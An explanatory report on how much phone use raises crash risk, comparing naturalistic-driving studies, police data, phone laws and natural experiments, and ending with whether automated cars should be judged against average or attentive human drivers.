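Counting near-crashes probably makes phones look safer than they are. A near-crash requires the driver to react in time, and a driver reading a message is less likely to. Reed, Hallett and colleagues note in *An Evaluation of the Use of Odds Ratios to Estimate the Association* that in an earlier American study of 100 cars, inattention was more common in more severe events.

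People who often use a phone at the wheel may also be riskier drivers in other ways. IIHS researchers reported in April 2026 that drivers handle their phones more when they are speeding, and that this increases the further they exceed the limit. Comparing different people therefore attributes to phone use some crashes that speeding or recklessness caused. Comparing drivers with themselves removes lasting differences between people, but it doesn't account for the same person tending to speed and text on the same trip. According to Owens and colleagues, Klauer and colleagues had earlier analysed the same data from the 100-car study both ways. Matching by driver, time and place lowered the odds ratio for the most complex distracting tasks from 3.1 to 2.1, and for moderately complex ones from 2.1 to 1.3.

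Drivers also choose when to use the phone, which can bias the comparison in the other direction. Suppose a driver's risk of crashing in an hour is 1 unit on a quiet road and 4 units on a busy one, and phoning doubles the risk on both. If the driver phones only on quiet roads, the risk while phoning is 2 units. If the phone-free hours are split equally between quiet and busy roads, the risk without the phone averages 2.5 units. The phone then appears to reduce the risk by a fifth, although it doubles it. Comparing only the hours on quiet roads would correctly show the doubling.

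If this second bias is stronger, matching for traffic should therefore raise the estimates. In SHRP 2, matching for traffic, driver and other conditions together lowered them, so the first bias seems to matter more. Owens and colleagues also found a higher odds ratio for visual-manual tasks in free-flowing traffic (2.5) than in heavier traffic (1.3), though the confidence intervals overlap widely. They suggest that drivers pay less attention when the road seems easy.

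Studies also differ in what they compare phone use with. Dingus and colleagues compared it with driving that involved no secondary task, but drivers spend about half their time doing something else as well. Owens and colleagues used both this comparison and one with all driving that didn't involve the phone task being studied. For texting, the odds ratio hardly changed, from 2.22 in the first comparison to 2.18 in the second. The second estimate is more precise (1.4 to 3.4) because it uses far more crashes. For hand-held talking, the odds ratio fell from 1.16 to 0.87, because the second comparison group included people who were texting.

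The odds ratio also depends on the type of crash. For visual-manual tasks, it was 7.8 (1.7 to 36.6) for crashes in which the driver ran into the vehicle ahead and 3.2 (1.3 to 7.7) for running off the road. The size of the first figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 20 crashes with a phone in use. Still, the pattern suggests that an average over all crashes understates how often drivers on the phone cause one, since it also counts drivers who were hit from behind while waiting at a red light, whether or not they were using a phone. The pattern also matters for benchmarks because the most typical failure of a phone user is hitting something ahead.

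Higgins and colleagues report that crash risk was 4.66 times as high during visual-manual tasks, but they calculated this among drivers who faced a sudden event, such as the car ahead braking. The figure therefore does not show whether phone use makes such events more common.

### Is talking dangerous?

Dingus and colleagues gave hand-held talking an odds ratio of 2.2 (1.6 to 3.1). Young rebuilt this estimate from the SHRP 2 database and got the same result from these counts:

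| | Talking on a hand-held phone | No secondary task |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 34 | 235 |
| Clips of ordinary driving | 626 | 9,420 |

The odds ratio for talking is 2.2 (34 ÷ 235, divided by 626 ÷ 9,420). However, 18 of the 34 talking drivers who crashed were also doing something else, such as dialling, browsing or a task unrelated to the phone, compared with only 92 of the 626 talking drivers in ordinary clips. The right-hand column contains nobody with a second task, so the 2.2 includes any effect of those other tasks. Leaving out drivers with a second task leaves 16 crashes and 534 clips for talking, and the odds ratio falls to 1.2 (0.7 to 2.0). Putting drivers with other tasks back into the comparison column instead gives about 1.3.

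This criticism is sound for the risk of conversation itself but weaker for the risk of making a call, which usually begins with reaching for the phone or dialling. Nine of the 22 extra tasks in the talking crashes involved handling the phone, a category that includes texting and browsing as well as reaching and dialling. EndDD, a campaign against distracted driving, quotes the same caveat from Klauer and colleagues, who found no clear increase in risk from talking but noted that drivers can rarely talk on a phone "without reaching for it".

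Young then removed every clip in which the driver had made an error, such as speeding or cutting a corner, which lowered the odds ratio for talking to 0.9 (0.3 to 2.3). This step makes sense only if talking does not cause the errors. If a driver cuts a corner because of a call, removing that crash removes part of the harm being measured. The most common error in the 34 talking crashes was a badly made turn, which occurred in 12 of them and which a distracted driver could easily make. Young argues that errors tend to begin before short secondary tasks and that talking reduces speeding. The estimate also rests on just five crashes, too few to show whether talking raises or lowers crash risk.

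Texting is still associated with a higher crash risk after the same corrections. Its odds ratio in Young's tables is 2.2 with other tasks removed, the same figure Owens and colleagues reached by matching, and 4.4 (2.2 to 8.1) with driving errors removed as well.

Other analyses of SHRP 2 disagree on whether hand-held talking raises crash risk. Owens and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.2 (0.5 to 2.7), and a later paper by Dingus and colleagues also found no clear increase. Kidd and McCartt found an increase, as did Guo and colleagues in 2016, though the latter only for drivers aged 16 to 29. Owens and colleagues report that the National Academies' analysis of rear-end crashes and near-crashes found an odds ratio of 0.1 for talking, compared with 5.6 for texting. The figure for talking covers only rear-end situations and may not hold at junctions.

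Outside SHRP 2, the best evidence on separate parts of a call comes from Fitch and colleagues. Reed and colleagues summarise the odds ratios from that study:

| Type of phone | All use | Talking only |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-held | 1.73 | 0.79 |
| Portable hands-free | 1.06 | 0.73 |
| Built into the car | 0.57 | 0.71 |

Only the 1.73 estimate is clearly different from 1. Talking carried about the same risk on all three types of phone, and the extra risk of hand-held phones came from handling them. This is one way to reconcile the studies, because phone bills record each call as one event, without separating the conversation from the reaching and dialling. It does not explain why the Toronto and Perth estimates were as high for hands-free phones as for hand-held ones. The talking figures also come from only 13, 9 and 6 events, which include crashes, near-crashes and milder conflicts.

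Young pools seven earlier results, including these three, and concludes that talking on any type of phone lowers the risk by about 30%, with an estimate of 0.69 (0.56 to 0.85). Before pooling the Toronto and Perth estimates, Young adjusted them from above 4 to about 0.6. More than half of the cases come from one study of OnStar, General Motors' built-in phone service, in which Young and Schreiner counted crashes severe enough to set off an airbag. According to Reed and colleagues, Braver, Lund and McCartt of IIHS objected in a review that the OnStar study had not accounted for other differences that could affect crash risk, and that OnStar users may not represent all hands-free callers.

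A call might slightly lower crash risk if it replaces texting, slows the driver down or keeps a tired driver awake. But the example of quiet and busy roads shows that choosing easy moments to call could produce a figure of 0.7 even if talking did some harm. The evidence is stronger for a near-normal risk from the conversation itself than for a benefit.

### Truck and bus fleets

Studies of commercial drivers have produced the most extreme figures. In 2009, Virginia Tech reported that truck drivers were 23.2 times as likely to have a crash, near-crash or similar event when texting, while talking on the phone made no difference. Virginia Tech argued that results from real driving should take precedence when they conflicted with simulator results. Reed and colleagues point out that the texting figure rests on 31 dangerous events and only 6 clips of ordinary driving in which the driver was texting.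 If the sample had included 12 such clips, the ratio would have been about half as large.

In 2010, Hickman and colleagues used a much larger set of recordings, from 13,306 commercial vehicles. Their odds ratio for texting and other internet use was 163.6, based on 90 dangerous events and 3 ordinary clips. The odds ratio was 0.89 for talking on a hand-held phone, not clearly different from 1, and 0.65 for hands-free talking, apparently a protective effect.

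Reed and colleagues repeated the analysis with another company's recordings, from 23,472 vehicles in the United States, Britain and New Zealand, mostly trucks and buses. The company withheld details of collisions for legal reasons, so the researchers counted only near-crashes. Every phone task had an odds ratio below 1, including 0.27 for hands-free use, 0.34 for hand-held use and 0.46 (0.29 to 0.73) for texting or dialling. Taken literally, the last figure means that texting or dialling roughly halves the risk of a near-crash. They called the result troubling and treated it as a warning about the method.

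One problem is that these fleets' devices save a clip only when the vehicle brakes, accelerates or corners harshly, or when it speeds. Reviewers then decide whether the clip shows a near-crash. The "ordinary" clips therefore also come from moments that triggered the recorder. If texting drivers often trigger it by speeding on empty roads, the ordinary clips will contain more texting than ordinary driving does.

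The published counts also cast doubt on the odds ratio of 0.46 for texting or dialling. These activities appeared in 22 of 9,723 near-crashes (0.23%) and in 93 of 89,167 ordinary clips (0.10%), and a simple comparison gives an odds ratio of about 2.2. The same calculation gives 1.6 for hand-held phones and 1.3 for hands-free ones. To get 0.46, the comparison group must have contained about two ordinary clips for every near-crash, but the full data contained about nine. Reed and colleagues do not give the counts for that group, so the reason for the difference is unclear. Their results are therefore poor evidence that phone use protects commercial drivers, and no evidence that texting does.

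The results on talking from the other truck studies are more plausible, but they may not apply to ordinary motorists. Reed and colleagues suggest that commercial drivers make short, routine work calls and spend more of their time on fast roads that demand less attention.

### Risk by task

Hands-free talking is the hardest task to measure because most naturalistic studies recorded no sound in the car. A driver who is talking with both hands on the wheel may be on a call, singing or talking to themselves. Owens and colleagues identified hands-free calls in only 2 of 566 crashes and 25 clips of ordinary driving. If such calls had no effect on crash risk, about 8 of the crashes should have involved one. The resulting odds ratio of 0.09 (0.01 to 0.75) is statistically significant, but they advise treating it with great caution.

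Estimates for rare tasks are unstable too. Dingus and colleagues found an odds ratio of 2.7 (1.5 to 5.1) for browsing, while Owens and colleagues found 0.7 (0.2 to 2.0) from 12 crashes. Browsing is unlikely to be safer than texting, since both require the driver to look at the screen.

None of these figures should be applied directly to deaths. The study by Owens and colleagues included no fatal crashes, as its publisher, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2018), warns, and the Toronto and Perth studies also left them out.

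Where they exist, the table gives matched estimates from Owens and colleagues first, because these estimates control best for differences between drivers and conditions. The estimates for reaching and dialling compare each task with all driving without that task, because there were too few crashes for a useful comparison with driving that involved no other task.

| Task | Matched estimate | Other estimates | How firm |
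|---|---|---|---|
| Texting | 2.2 (1.1 to 4.6) | 6.1 (4.5 to 8.2) in SHRP 2 without matching; 3.9 (1.6 to 9.3) for novices | Firm that the risk rises; the size is uncertain, probably between 2 and 6 |
| Reaching for or answering a phone | 2.6 (1.2 to 5.6) | 4.8 (2.7 to 8.4) without matching; 7.1 (2.6 to 18.8) for novices | Fairly firm that the risk rises; the matched figure rests on 13 crashes |
| Dialling by hand | 2.9 (0.8 to 10.5) | 12.2 (5.6 to 26.4) without matching; 2.5 (1.4 to 4.5) for experienced adults | An increase is likely, but the matched figure rests on 5 crashes |
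| Talking on a hand-held phone | 1.2 (0.5 to 2.7) | 2.2 (1.6 to 3.1) without matching; 1.2 (0.7 to 2.0) with other tasks removed | Probably close to normal risk; a moderate increase is still possible, especially for young drivers |
| Talking hands-free | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.75), from 2 crashes | 3.8 (1.8 to 8.0) in Perth; about 0.7 in Fitch and colleagues | Weak; the studies conflict and the video evidence is thin |

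## How many crashes would disappear if drivers stopped using phones?

Texting at least doubles a driver's crash risk, but few drivers are texting at any given moment, so ending phone use would prevent a much smaller share of crashes than the increased risk might suggest. US police reports record phone use in about 1% of crashes. Estimates that combine crash risk with the time drivers spend on their phones range from about 3% to well over 10% of crashes.

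### What the police record

According to NHTSA, 3,208 people in the United States died in 2024 in crashes involving a driver reported as distracted, or 8% of all road deaths. Of these, 437 died in crashes in which a driver was reported to be using a phone, or about 1% of all road deaths. Among crashes of every severity, police reported distraction in 12%. They reported phone use in 9% of those distraction crashes, or about 1% of all crashes. The 2021 figures were almost the same, at 13% and 8%.

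Police usually arrive after the crash and often have only the driver's word for what happened. Drivers have good reason not to admit to texting, and police cannot question those who died. Some states' report forms have no box for distraction, and NHTSA leaves drivers out of its distraction count when that part of the form is blank. Other errors inflate the count, which includes drivers whom police described only as "careless/inattentive" and some who may have been looking at a street sign.

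The phone's share of distraction crashes is especially uncertain because police often record distraction without saying what caused it. More than 90% of distraction crashes are not recorded as involving phones, but these include every case in which the officer gave no details, as well as crashes involving daydreaming, eating and talking to passengers. *A Survey of Driver Distraction and Inattention in Popular Commercial Software-Defined Vehicles* (Zhao and He, 2025) nevertheless attributes all of them to causes other than phones, mainly the car's own controls.

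NHTSA also cites a much higher estimate from a 2023 study of crash costs by Blincoe and colleagues. Using naturalistic video instead of police reports, they estimated that distraction played a part in 29% of all crashes and 10,546 deaths in 2019, and that phones caused 6% of crashes, about six times the police figure for phones. The phone apps in the IIHS comparison described earlier also showed far more phone use before crashes than police had noted. IIHS's *Arizona's 'no holding' law cuts handheld calls but not other phone use* (2025) states that there are no reliable estimates of how many crashes distracted drivers cause.

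*Hands on the Wheel, Eyes on the Phone* (Brands, Klingen and Ostermeijer, 2020) attributes around 10% of vehicles' involvement in accidents in the Netherlands to smartphones. Applied to the European Union, where about 25,000 people died on the roads in 2018, this would mean up to 2,500 deaths a year. The 10% figure is a statistical estimate based on a change in phone charges, described below, not a police count.

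### How often drivers use their phones

The main US source on phone use is a roadside survey, NHTSA's *Driver Electronic Device Use in 2024* (2026), for which observers watched 64,151 vehicles at 1,420 sites. They saw 4.5% of drivers handling a device, up from 3.0% a year earlier, and another 1.9% holding a phone to the ear, so about 6.4% of drivers were using a hand-held phone at a typical daylight moment. Among drivers who looked younger than 25, 8.7% were handling a device. Drivers with a passenger handled devices less than half as often as those driving alone.

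The survey covers only vehicles stopped at signs or lights between about 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. in June. Many people pick up the phone at a red light, so the share of moving drivers on a phone may be lower. NHTSA redesigned the sample for 2024, shifting it towards larger roads, which may explain some of the increase from 3.0% to 4.5%.

Cambridge Mobile Telematics, which collects data from safe-driving apps, found that drivers tapped their screens for 1 minute and 56 seconds per hour of driving in 2024, according to the Colorado Department of Transportation. That is 3.2% of driving time and the lowest level since 2020. People who let an app track their driving may be more careful than others, so 3.2% is probably too low for drivers in general.

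### From crash risk to a share of all crashes

The population attributable fraction is the share of all crashes that would not happen if nobody used a phone, assuming that phone use causes the extra risk. Let p be the share of driving time that people spend on the phone, and R the number of times likelier a crash is during that time. If driving without a phone produces r crashes per hour, driving with one produces R × r. The average for all driving is

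r(1 − p) + Rrp = r[1 + p(R − 1)]

Without phones, the rate would be r. The share of crashes removed is the difference between the two rates divided by the average:

p(R − 1) ÷ [1 + p(R − 1)]

If drivers use hand-held phones for 6% of their driving time (p), and the odds ratio of 3.6 from Dingus and colleagues is used as the relative crash risk (R), then p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1)) = 0.156 / 1.156, so about 13.5% of today's crashes would disappear if drivers stopped using hand-held phones.

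The answer changes a great deal with the inputs, all of which come from sources already described.

| Phone use counted | Share of driving time | Risk ratio | Crashes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any hand-held use, risk from Dingus and colleagues | 6% | 3.6 | 13.5% |
| Handling a phone, if all of it were as risky as texting in the same analysis | 4.5% | 6.1 | 18.7% |
| Handling a phone, matched estimate from Owens and colleagues | 4.5% | 1.8 | 3.5% |
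| Tapping the screen, matched estimate for texting | 3.2% | 2.2 | 3.7% |

The matched estimate of 1.8 has a confidence interval of 1.0 to 3.3, so the result in that row could be anything from zero to about 9%.

The odds ratio of 3.6 is too high for this formula because it compares phone use with doing nothing but driving. A driver who puts the phone down may start eating or adjusting the radio instead, so the formula needs a comparison with all driving without a phone. Goodall's figures imply that driving in general is about 1.5 times as risky as attentive driving, which allows a rough correction. If hand-held phone use is 3.6 times as risky as attentive driving and takes up 6% of driving time, the other 94% must be about 1.37 times as risky for the average to be 1.5. Ending phone use would lower the average from 1.5 to 1.37, which removes about 9% of crashes instead of 13.5%.

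The estimates can also be checked against how often drivers are using a phone when they crash. If drivers use phones 6% of the time and this multiplies their crash risk by 3.6, a phone should be in use in about 19% of crashes (0.06 × 3.6 ÷ 1.156). The IIHS apps recorded phone use before only 7% to 8% of crashes, even counting any use in the previous 30 seconds. With 3.2% and 2.2 instead, the expected share is 6.8%, much closer to what the apps recorded. Both sets of app data come from volunteers, so the match may not hold for all drivers, but it suggests that 13.5% is an upper estimate of the crashes that would disappear. A figure between about 4% and 9% is easier to defend, and the 6% estimate from Blincoe and colleagues lies within that range.

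The formula's answer is too low because it holds fixed the crash rate of drivers who are not on the phone. Some of them crash because a driver on the phone hits them, so their rate would also fall if phone use stopped. This could matter, since nearly half of the people who died in US distraction crashes in 2024 were outside the distracted driver's car, including 856 occupants of other vehicles and 639 pedestrians, cyclists and others.

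If drivers stopped using phones, they would still crash more often than attentive drivers. In the invented city from the first section, if ending phone use prevented 4% to 9% of crashes, the rate would fall from 400 per 100 million miles to between 364 and 384. The rate for attentive drivers is about 267, so most of the gap between average and attentive drivers comes from other forms of distraction.

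### Do phone laws reduce crashes?

If phones cause crashes, places that reduce phone use should have fewer crashes. National trends are a poor test of this because total hand-held use has changed little. According to the National Safety Council, the share of US drivers handling a device doubled between 2015 and 2024, while fatal crashes involving distraction fell by nearly 9%. But the share holding a phone to the ear halved, from 3.8% to 1.9%, so total hand-held use rose only from 6.0% to 6.4%. Even with a risk ratio of 3.6, that would add only about 1% to crashes, far too little to notice among changes in cars, roads and police reporting.

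Laws give a better test because they begin on a known date and neighbouring states can serve as a comparison. Early results were discouraging. In 2015, IIHS said that its own research and that of its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, showed that bans reduced phone use but not crashes. Its researchers suggested that drivers had switched to hands-free calls or found other distractions. Kolko (2009) reported that fatal crashes fell after states banned hand-held phones. *Driving under the (Cellular) Influence* (Bhargava and Pathania, 2013) repeated the analysis with separate trends for each region and found weaker evidence.

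The type of phone use that a law prevents may explain the early results. Arizona banned holding a phone in 2019, and police could issue fines from January 2021. Reagan and Cicchino (2026), in *Evaluation of Arizona's statewide handheld cellphone ban*, compared drivers there with drivers in Nevada, which already banned texting and hand-held calls. By 2024, Arizona drivers were spending 26% less time on hand-held calls, which probably carry close to normal risk, but their typing and scrolling, which are more dangerous, had not clearly changed. A ban with this effect would reduce phone use without reducing crashes much, even if texting is very dangerous. Arizona police also issued a third fewer citations in 2024 than in 2021.

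Stricter laws have had better results in some states. In 2017, California, Oregon and Washington extended their bans to cover more kinds of phone use. *The association between strengthened cellphone laws and police-reported rear-end crash rates* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2023) compared these states with Colorado and Idaho from 2015 to 2019. Rear-end crashes with injuries fell by 10.9% in Washington and 8.8% in Oregon relative to the comparison states, but did not change in California. Reagan and colleagues suggest that differences in wording, enforcement and penalties may explain why the results varied.

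Washington's fall is almost too large for the law to explain. Roadside observers saw about 2% of US drivers handling a device in 2017. Even with the odds ratio of 7.8 that Owens and colleagues found for running into the vehicle ahead, ending all of that use would remove about 12% of such crashes. To cause the whole fall, the law would have had to stop nearly all drivers from handling devices. Washington drivers may have used phones more than the national average, or the true risk may be higher, since the 7.8 estimate is very uncertain. Something other than the law may also have changed.

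Officials sometimes credit new laws with far larger effects than they could have had. Iowa's hands-free law took effect in July 2025, but police issued only warnings until January 2026. *Iowa sees lowest annual traffic death toll in 100 years* (Andersen, 2026) reports that the state had 260 road deaths in 2025, down from 357 in 2024 and the fewest in a century. Officials partly credited the law. A state patrol sergeant told radio station KASI that there were 17 fewer deaths in the first half of the year than a year earlier, and about 80 fewer in the second half (*Iowa State Patrol Credits Hands‑Free Law for Record‑Low Traffic Fatalities*, 2026).

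The timing of Iowa's fall in deaths fits its hands-free law, but the fall is too large for the law to account for. Even if every Iowa driver had stopped using a phone for the whole year, the upper estimate of 13.5% implies about 48 lives saved, half the actual fall. Cambridge Mobile Telematics' *Distracted Driving Down in First Year of Iowa's Hands-Free Law* (2026) reports that phone handling fell by only 6.9% between July 2025 and May 2026, and estimates that this helped prevent three deaths. Taking 6.9% of the 48 lives gives about the same number. Colorado's law reduced distraction by 4.7% in a year, according to the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Colorado's hands-free law linked to 4.7% drop in distracted driving*.

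### Cheaper calls after 9 p.m.

Bhargava and Pathania found a case in which many drivers started using their phones at the same time for a reason unrelated to driving. Between 2002 and 2005, most American phone plans made calls cheaper after 9 p.m. on weekdays. If calls caused crashes, crashes should have jumped at 9 p.m.

To check that drivers responded to the price, the researchers obtained 11 days of calls from an area near a Californian city centre. They kept only calls that passed through several phone masts, because those callers were moving. The number of these calls jumped by 7.2% at 9 p.m. from Monday to Thursday, with no similar jump at weekends. The researchers then compared crashes in the hours before and after 9 p.m. in California and other states. Police tend to round crash times to the hour, which creates a false peak at exactly 9 p.m., so the researchers subtracted the change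 at the same time of day in 1995 to 1998, before plans with cheaper calls from 9 p.m. were common.

Crashes did not rise. The estimated change in 2005 was a fall of 1.4%, with a confidence interval reaching up to a rise of 1.2%. Bhargava and Pathania put the share of drivers on a call at about 10%, so a 7.2% jump adds 0.72 percentage points. If a call made a crash 4.3 times as likely, as Redelmeier and Tibshirani estimated, the formula predicts that crashes would have risen by about 1.8%. A rise of 1.2% corresponds to a risk ratio of 3.0, the highest value Bhargava and Pathania consider compatible with their data.

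That limit depends on how many of the callers were drivers. Some of the moving callers were passengers, and in the most extreme case that Bhargava and Pathania considered, drivers' calls rose by only 5.4%, which would put the limit at about 3.8. This is still below the Toronto study's estimate of 4.3, but well inside its confidence interval of 3.0 to 6.5. The result covers only evening calls in the years before smartphones. It is consistent with the video evidence that talking carries close to normal risk, but it does not provide evidence about texting.

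### Do heavier phone users crash more?

*Relationship of near-crash/crash risk to time spent on a cell phone* (Farmer, Klauer and colleagues, 2015) tested whether drivers' risk of a crash or near-crash rises with the time they spend on the phone. The study recorded 105 drivers for a year and estimated the share of driving time each spent on the phone in every three-month period. Drivers interacted with a phone for 11.7% of their driving time, mostly talking or holding it. They were about 17% more likely to have a crash or near-crash while doing so, mainly because reaching for, answering or dialling a phone nearly tripled the risk. Yet drivers who increased their phone use did not have more crashes and near-crashes overall.

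Farmer and colleagues suggest that drivers compensate for the risk of phone use, since they were travelling 5 to 6 mph slower around the start of a call than at other times. Phones may also have replaced other distractions. But the study could hardly have detected the effect of phone use on total risk. If phone use raises risk by 17%, going from never using a phone to using it for a fifth of all driving time raises a driver's total risk by only 3.4%. Crashes and near-crashes among 105 drivers vary far more than that by chance. Removing all phone use from this group would prevent about 2% of their crashes and near-crashes. This figure is low partly because the recordings date from 2003 and 2004, when people mostly used phones to talk.

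### Cheaper data for foreign drivers

In June 2017, the European Union abolished the extra charges for using a phone in other member countries. Travellers' mobile data use then grew much faster than before, while use at home continued on its previous trend. Brands and colleagues used Dutch police records from 2014 to 2018 to compare accidents involving cars registered elsewhere in the EU with those involving Dutch cars. After the change, foreign cars' involvement in accidents rose by around 10% relative to Dutch cars, mainly on urban roads. Brands and colleagues calculate that this corresponds to an odds ratio of about 3.8.

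This is stronger evidence of harm from smartphones than the 9 p.m. result because it includes messages, browsing and apps as well as calls. But it is less direct, because Brands and colleagues had no data on phone use inside cars. They also estimated how much foreigners drove partly from hotel stays, so a rise in driving by visitors who did not stay in hotels could look like a rise in risk. Tourists may also use phones differently from local drivers, for example to find their way around an unfamiliar city. The estimate of 2,500 deaths a year depends on the effect being the same for everyone in the EU.

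### Album releases

*Smartphones, Online Music Streaming, and Traffic Fatalities* (Patel, Worsham and colleagues, 2026), the most widely reported recent study, compared US road deaths on the release days of the ten most-streamed albums of 2017 to 2022 with deaths on the ten days before and after each. Record companies choose release dates without regard to road conditions (Euronews, 2026), so any increase should be due to the album. On release days, streaming rose by 43% and deaths rose by 15%, from 120.9 to 139.1 per day. The confidence interval for the extra deaths runs from about 5 to 32 per day. The increase was larger among young drivers, people alone in the car and crashes without alcohol, as one would expect if distraction were the cause.

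Gaurav Sood re-analysed the data and found a similar increase in deaths for the original ten albums, but almost none (1.4 deaths) for seven major albums released in 2023 and 2024. The blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science quoted his results in *Did Taylor Swift kill a bunch of people?* (2026). Albums with more streams did not come with more deaths. The album with the most first-day streams, Taylor Swift's *The Tortured Poets Department*, came with two fewer deaths than expected. One album, *Her Loss* by Drake and 21 Savage, accounted for about a third of the original effect.

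A 15% rise is also implausibly large. If drivers normally use phones 6% of the time and the risk ratio is 3.6, phone use at the wheel would have to more than double, to nearly 13%, for the whole day. Streaming rose by less than half, and much of the increase must have happened outside cars. Patel and colleagues measured streaming across the country and did not know whether the drivers in the crashes were using their phones.

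## Should automated cars be compared with average drivers or attentive ones?

In the invented city from the first section, human drivers have 400 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, and would have about 267 if they were always attentive. The choice of benchmark matters for an automated fleet that falls between these figures, such as one with 300 crashes over the same distance. Some people would allow that fleet because it would prevent some of today's crashes, and others would refuse it because it crashes more than attentive drivers would. A third group thinks the overall crash rate is the wrong test and would look for particular mistakes or unreasonable risk.

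### The case for the average driver

Automated cars share the road with real drivers, including those who text, so a fleet that crashes less than those drivers do prevents deaths. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tested this argument with a model that compared allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them early saved more lives in most of the futures they simulated.

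A simplified version with invented figures shows why. Suppose automated cars could take over 10% of US driving today, and that they start out 10% safer than the average driver and improve steadily to 75% safer in ten years. Over the decade they would be 42.5% safer on average. About 39,000 people a year die on US roads, so allowing the cars now would save about 16,600 lives (39,000 × 10% × 42.5% × 10 years). Waiting until the cars are 75% safer would save none of them. If the cars improve partly by driving on public roads, waiting would also delay their reaching 75%.

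In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin (2026), a neurosurgeon, blames public resistance to this reasoning on a bias. Nearly all drivers think they are better than average, so they judge the machine against an idealised version of themselves. When a power cut darkened traffic signals across a third of San Francisco in December 2025, videos showed Waymo's cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on. The cars were waiting for remote staff to confirm that they could go, and none of them crashed. By contrast, the roughly 115 American road deaths on an average day get little news coverage.

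That is a good argument against demanding perfection but a weak one against the attentive-driver benchmark. Slotkin cites Waymo's own figures, which show 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers had on the same roads. Goodall estimates that attentive drivers have only about a third fewer crashes than drivers in general, although the estimate covers mostly minor crashes. A fleet with Waymo's record would pass either benchmark easily.

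The estimate of lives saved also depends on the cars improving after regulators approve them. If they stayed 10% safer for the whole decade, they would save 3,900 lives instead of 16,600. That is still a benefit, but a much smaller one to weigh against the risk of a fleet that may have serious faults.

A 10% advantage is also very hard to confirm. Chance alone can move a count of about 384 deaths by 10% in either direction (1.96 divided by the square root of 384 is 0.1). A fleet that is 10% safer than the average US driver would need to drive roughly 36 billion miles to have that many deaths. Waymo had driven about 220 million miles when Slotkin wrote. Regulators can look at less serious crashes, which are far more common, but a fleet with fewer of those does not necessarily cause fewer deaths. A regulator who approves a fleet because it appears slightly safer than average could therefore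 be approving one that is less safe.

### The case for the attentive driver

The average includes drivers who are breaking the law. A driver who hits a cyclist while texting cannot defend themselves by pointing out that 4.5% of other drivers are also handling a device. The UK government (2022) used this reasoning when it proposed a standard for self-driving vehicles. The law requires human drivers to be competent and careful, so it should require the same of self-driving vehicles.

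Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that a good overall record does not excuse negligent driving on a particular occasion. Suppose a fleet in the invented city has 380 crashes per 100 million miles, fewer than the average of 400, but in 50 of them the car drove through a red light that any attentive person would have seen. If a person drove through those lights, a court would not ask how safely that person had driven for the rest of the year.

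One reply is that no real person drives at that level all the time, as Kusano and colleagues acknowledge about their own model. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA), a British safety charity, agrees in *Automated vehicles* (2025) that even careful and competent drivers have momentary lapses. But the law holds people to that level at every moment, and a lapse that kills someone can still be an offence.

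In practice, attentive drivers are also hard to use as a benchmark because they have no crash record of their own. Researchers have to estimate one, as Goodall did, or use a computer model, and the choices they make in either method can raise or lower the standard. For example, an automated car might outperform a modeled driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds but not one who reacts in 1 second.

RoSPA objects that the attentive-driver benchmark is too low. It wants careful human driving to be "a floor, not a ceiling", because an automated car has better sensors than a person and monitors the road continuously. The benchmark is therefore a compromise, stricter than Kalra and Groves would want but looser than safety charities would like.

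### The case for ruling out particular failures

A driver who reacts late after reading a message has made a bad decision that other people can understand and sometimes forgive. An automated car cannot be distracted by a phone, so if it reacts equally late with a clear view, something is wrong with how it detects objects or decides to brake. In the simulator study by Drews and colleagues, reading a text delayed braking by about 0.6 seconds, which is 8 metres of road at 30 mph. An automated car that regularly needs those extra 8 metres has a defect, whatever its fleet's crash rate.

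The fault would also be much more widespread. About one driver in 22 is handling a device at a typical moment, while every car running the same software has the same fault all the time. But the maker can correct it in every car at once, whereas campaigns against texting have to persuade drivers one by one. Both points are reasons to fix a known failure, even in a fleet that is safer than average.

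The weakness of this position is that a rule against late braking must specify how soon the car should have braked, and the obvious source for that figure is an attentive driver in the same situation. The failure-specific benchmark therefore depends on how attentive drivers behave to define the failure, even if it does not require their crash rate.

Zero tolerance can also make a car worse. If engineers make a car more sensitive so that it brakes earlier, it will also brake for shadows and plastic bags, and the driver behind may run into it. A list of forbidden failures has to allow for that trade-off. Such lists also tend to consist of human failures, because those are the ones we know. A list based on police reports would not have included the stoppages in San Francisco, which happened because cars sent requests for help faster than remote staff could answer them.

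### The case for no human benchmark

Some engineers and companies would drop the comparison with people and require only that the system be free from unreasonable risk. The maker would identify what could go wrong, reduce each risk as far as is reasonable, and present the evidence in a document called a safety case. This suits machines that fail in unfamiliar ways, such as through a faulty software update, because no human crash rate exists for those failures. The European Union's rule for approving fully automated vehicles already calls for documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risks to the people inside and to other road users.

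The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the makers of most vehicles sold in the United States, told NHTSA that the phrase "competent and careful human driver" has no objective measure, and does not identify the baseline or how a company would show that its car is equivalent. The Alliance recommended specific tests with agreed pass marks, and asked NHTSA to rewrite absolute requirements in terms of unreasonable risk.

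The complaint about measurement is fair, but it applies at least as strongly to "unreasonable", which gives a regulator even less to compare a car with. Pass marks for individual tests have the same problem. If a test has a pedestrian step out from behind a parked van, someone must decide at what speed the car should still be able to stop. Engineers can calculate the upper limit from the brakes, but below that limit, the pass mark is usually based on what a good driver would manage.

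### Whom does a robotaxi replace?

The argument about lives saved assumes that an automated car replaces an average driver, but a robotaxi replaces whoever would otherwise have driven its passenger. The table shows what happens when a fleet with 300 crashes per 100 million miles starts operating in the invented city.

| Who would otherwise have driven | Their crashes per 100 million miles | Change with the robotaxi |
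|---|---|---|
| A driver using a phone throughout | 1,091 | 791 fewer |
| An average driver | 400 | 100 fewer |
| An attentive driver | 267 | 33 more |
| Nobody, because the trip is new | 0 | 300 more |

An automated car most benefits a passenger who would otherwise have texted while driving and can now text safely. Someone who would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober, careful driver is slightly worse off. If a quarter of the fleet's miles replace average drivers and the rest replace attentive ones, the fleet makes almost no difference to the number of crashes.

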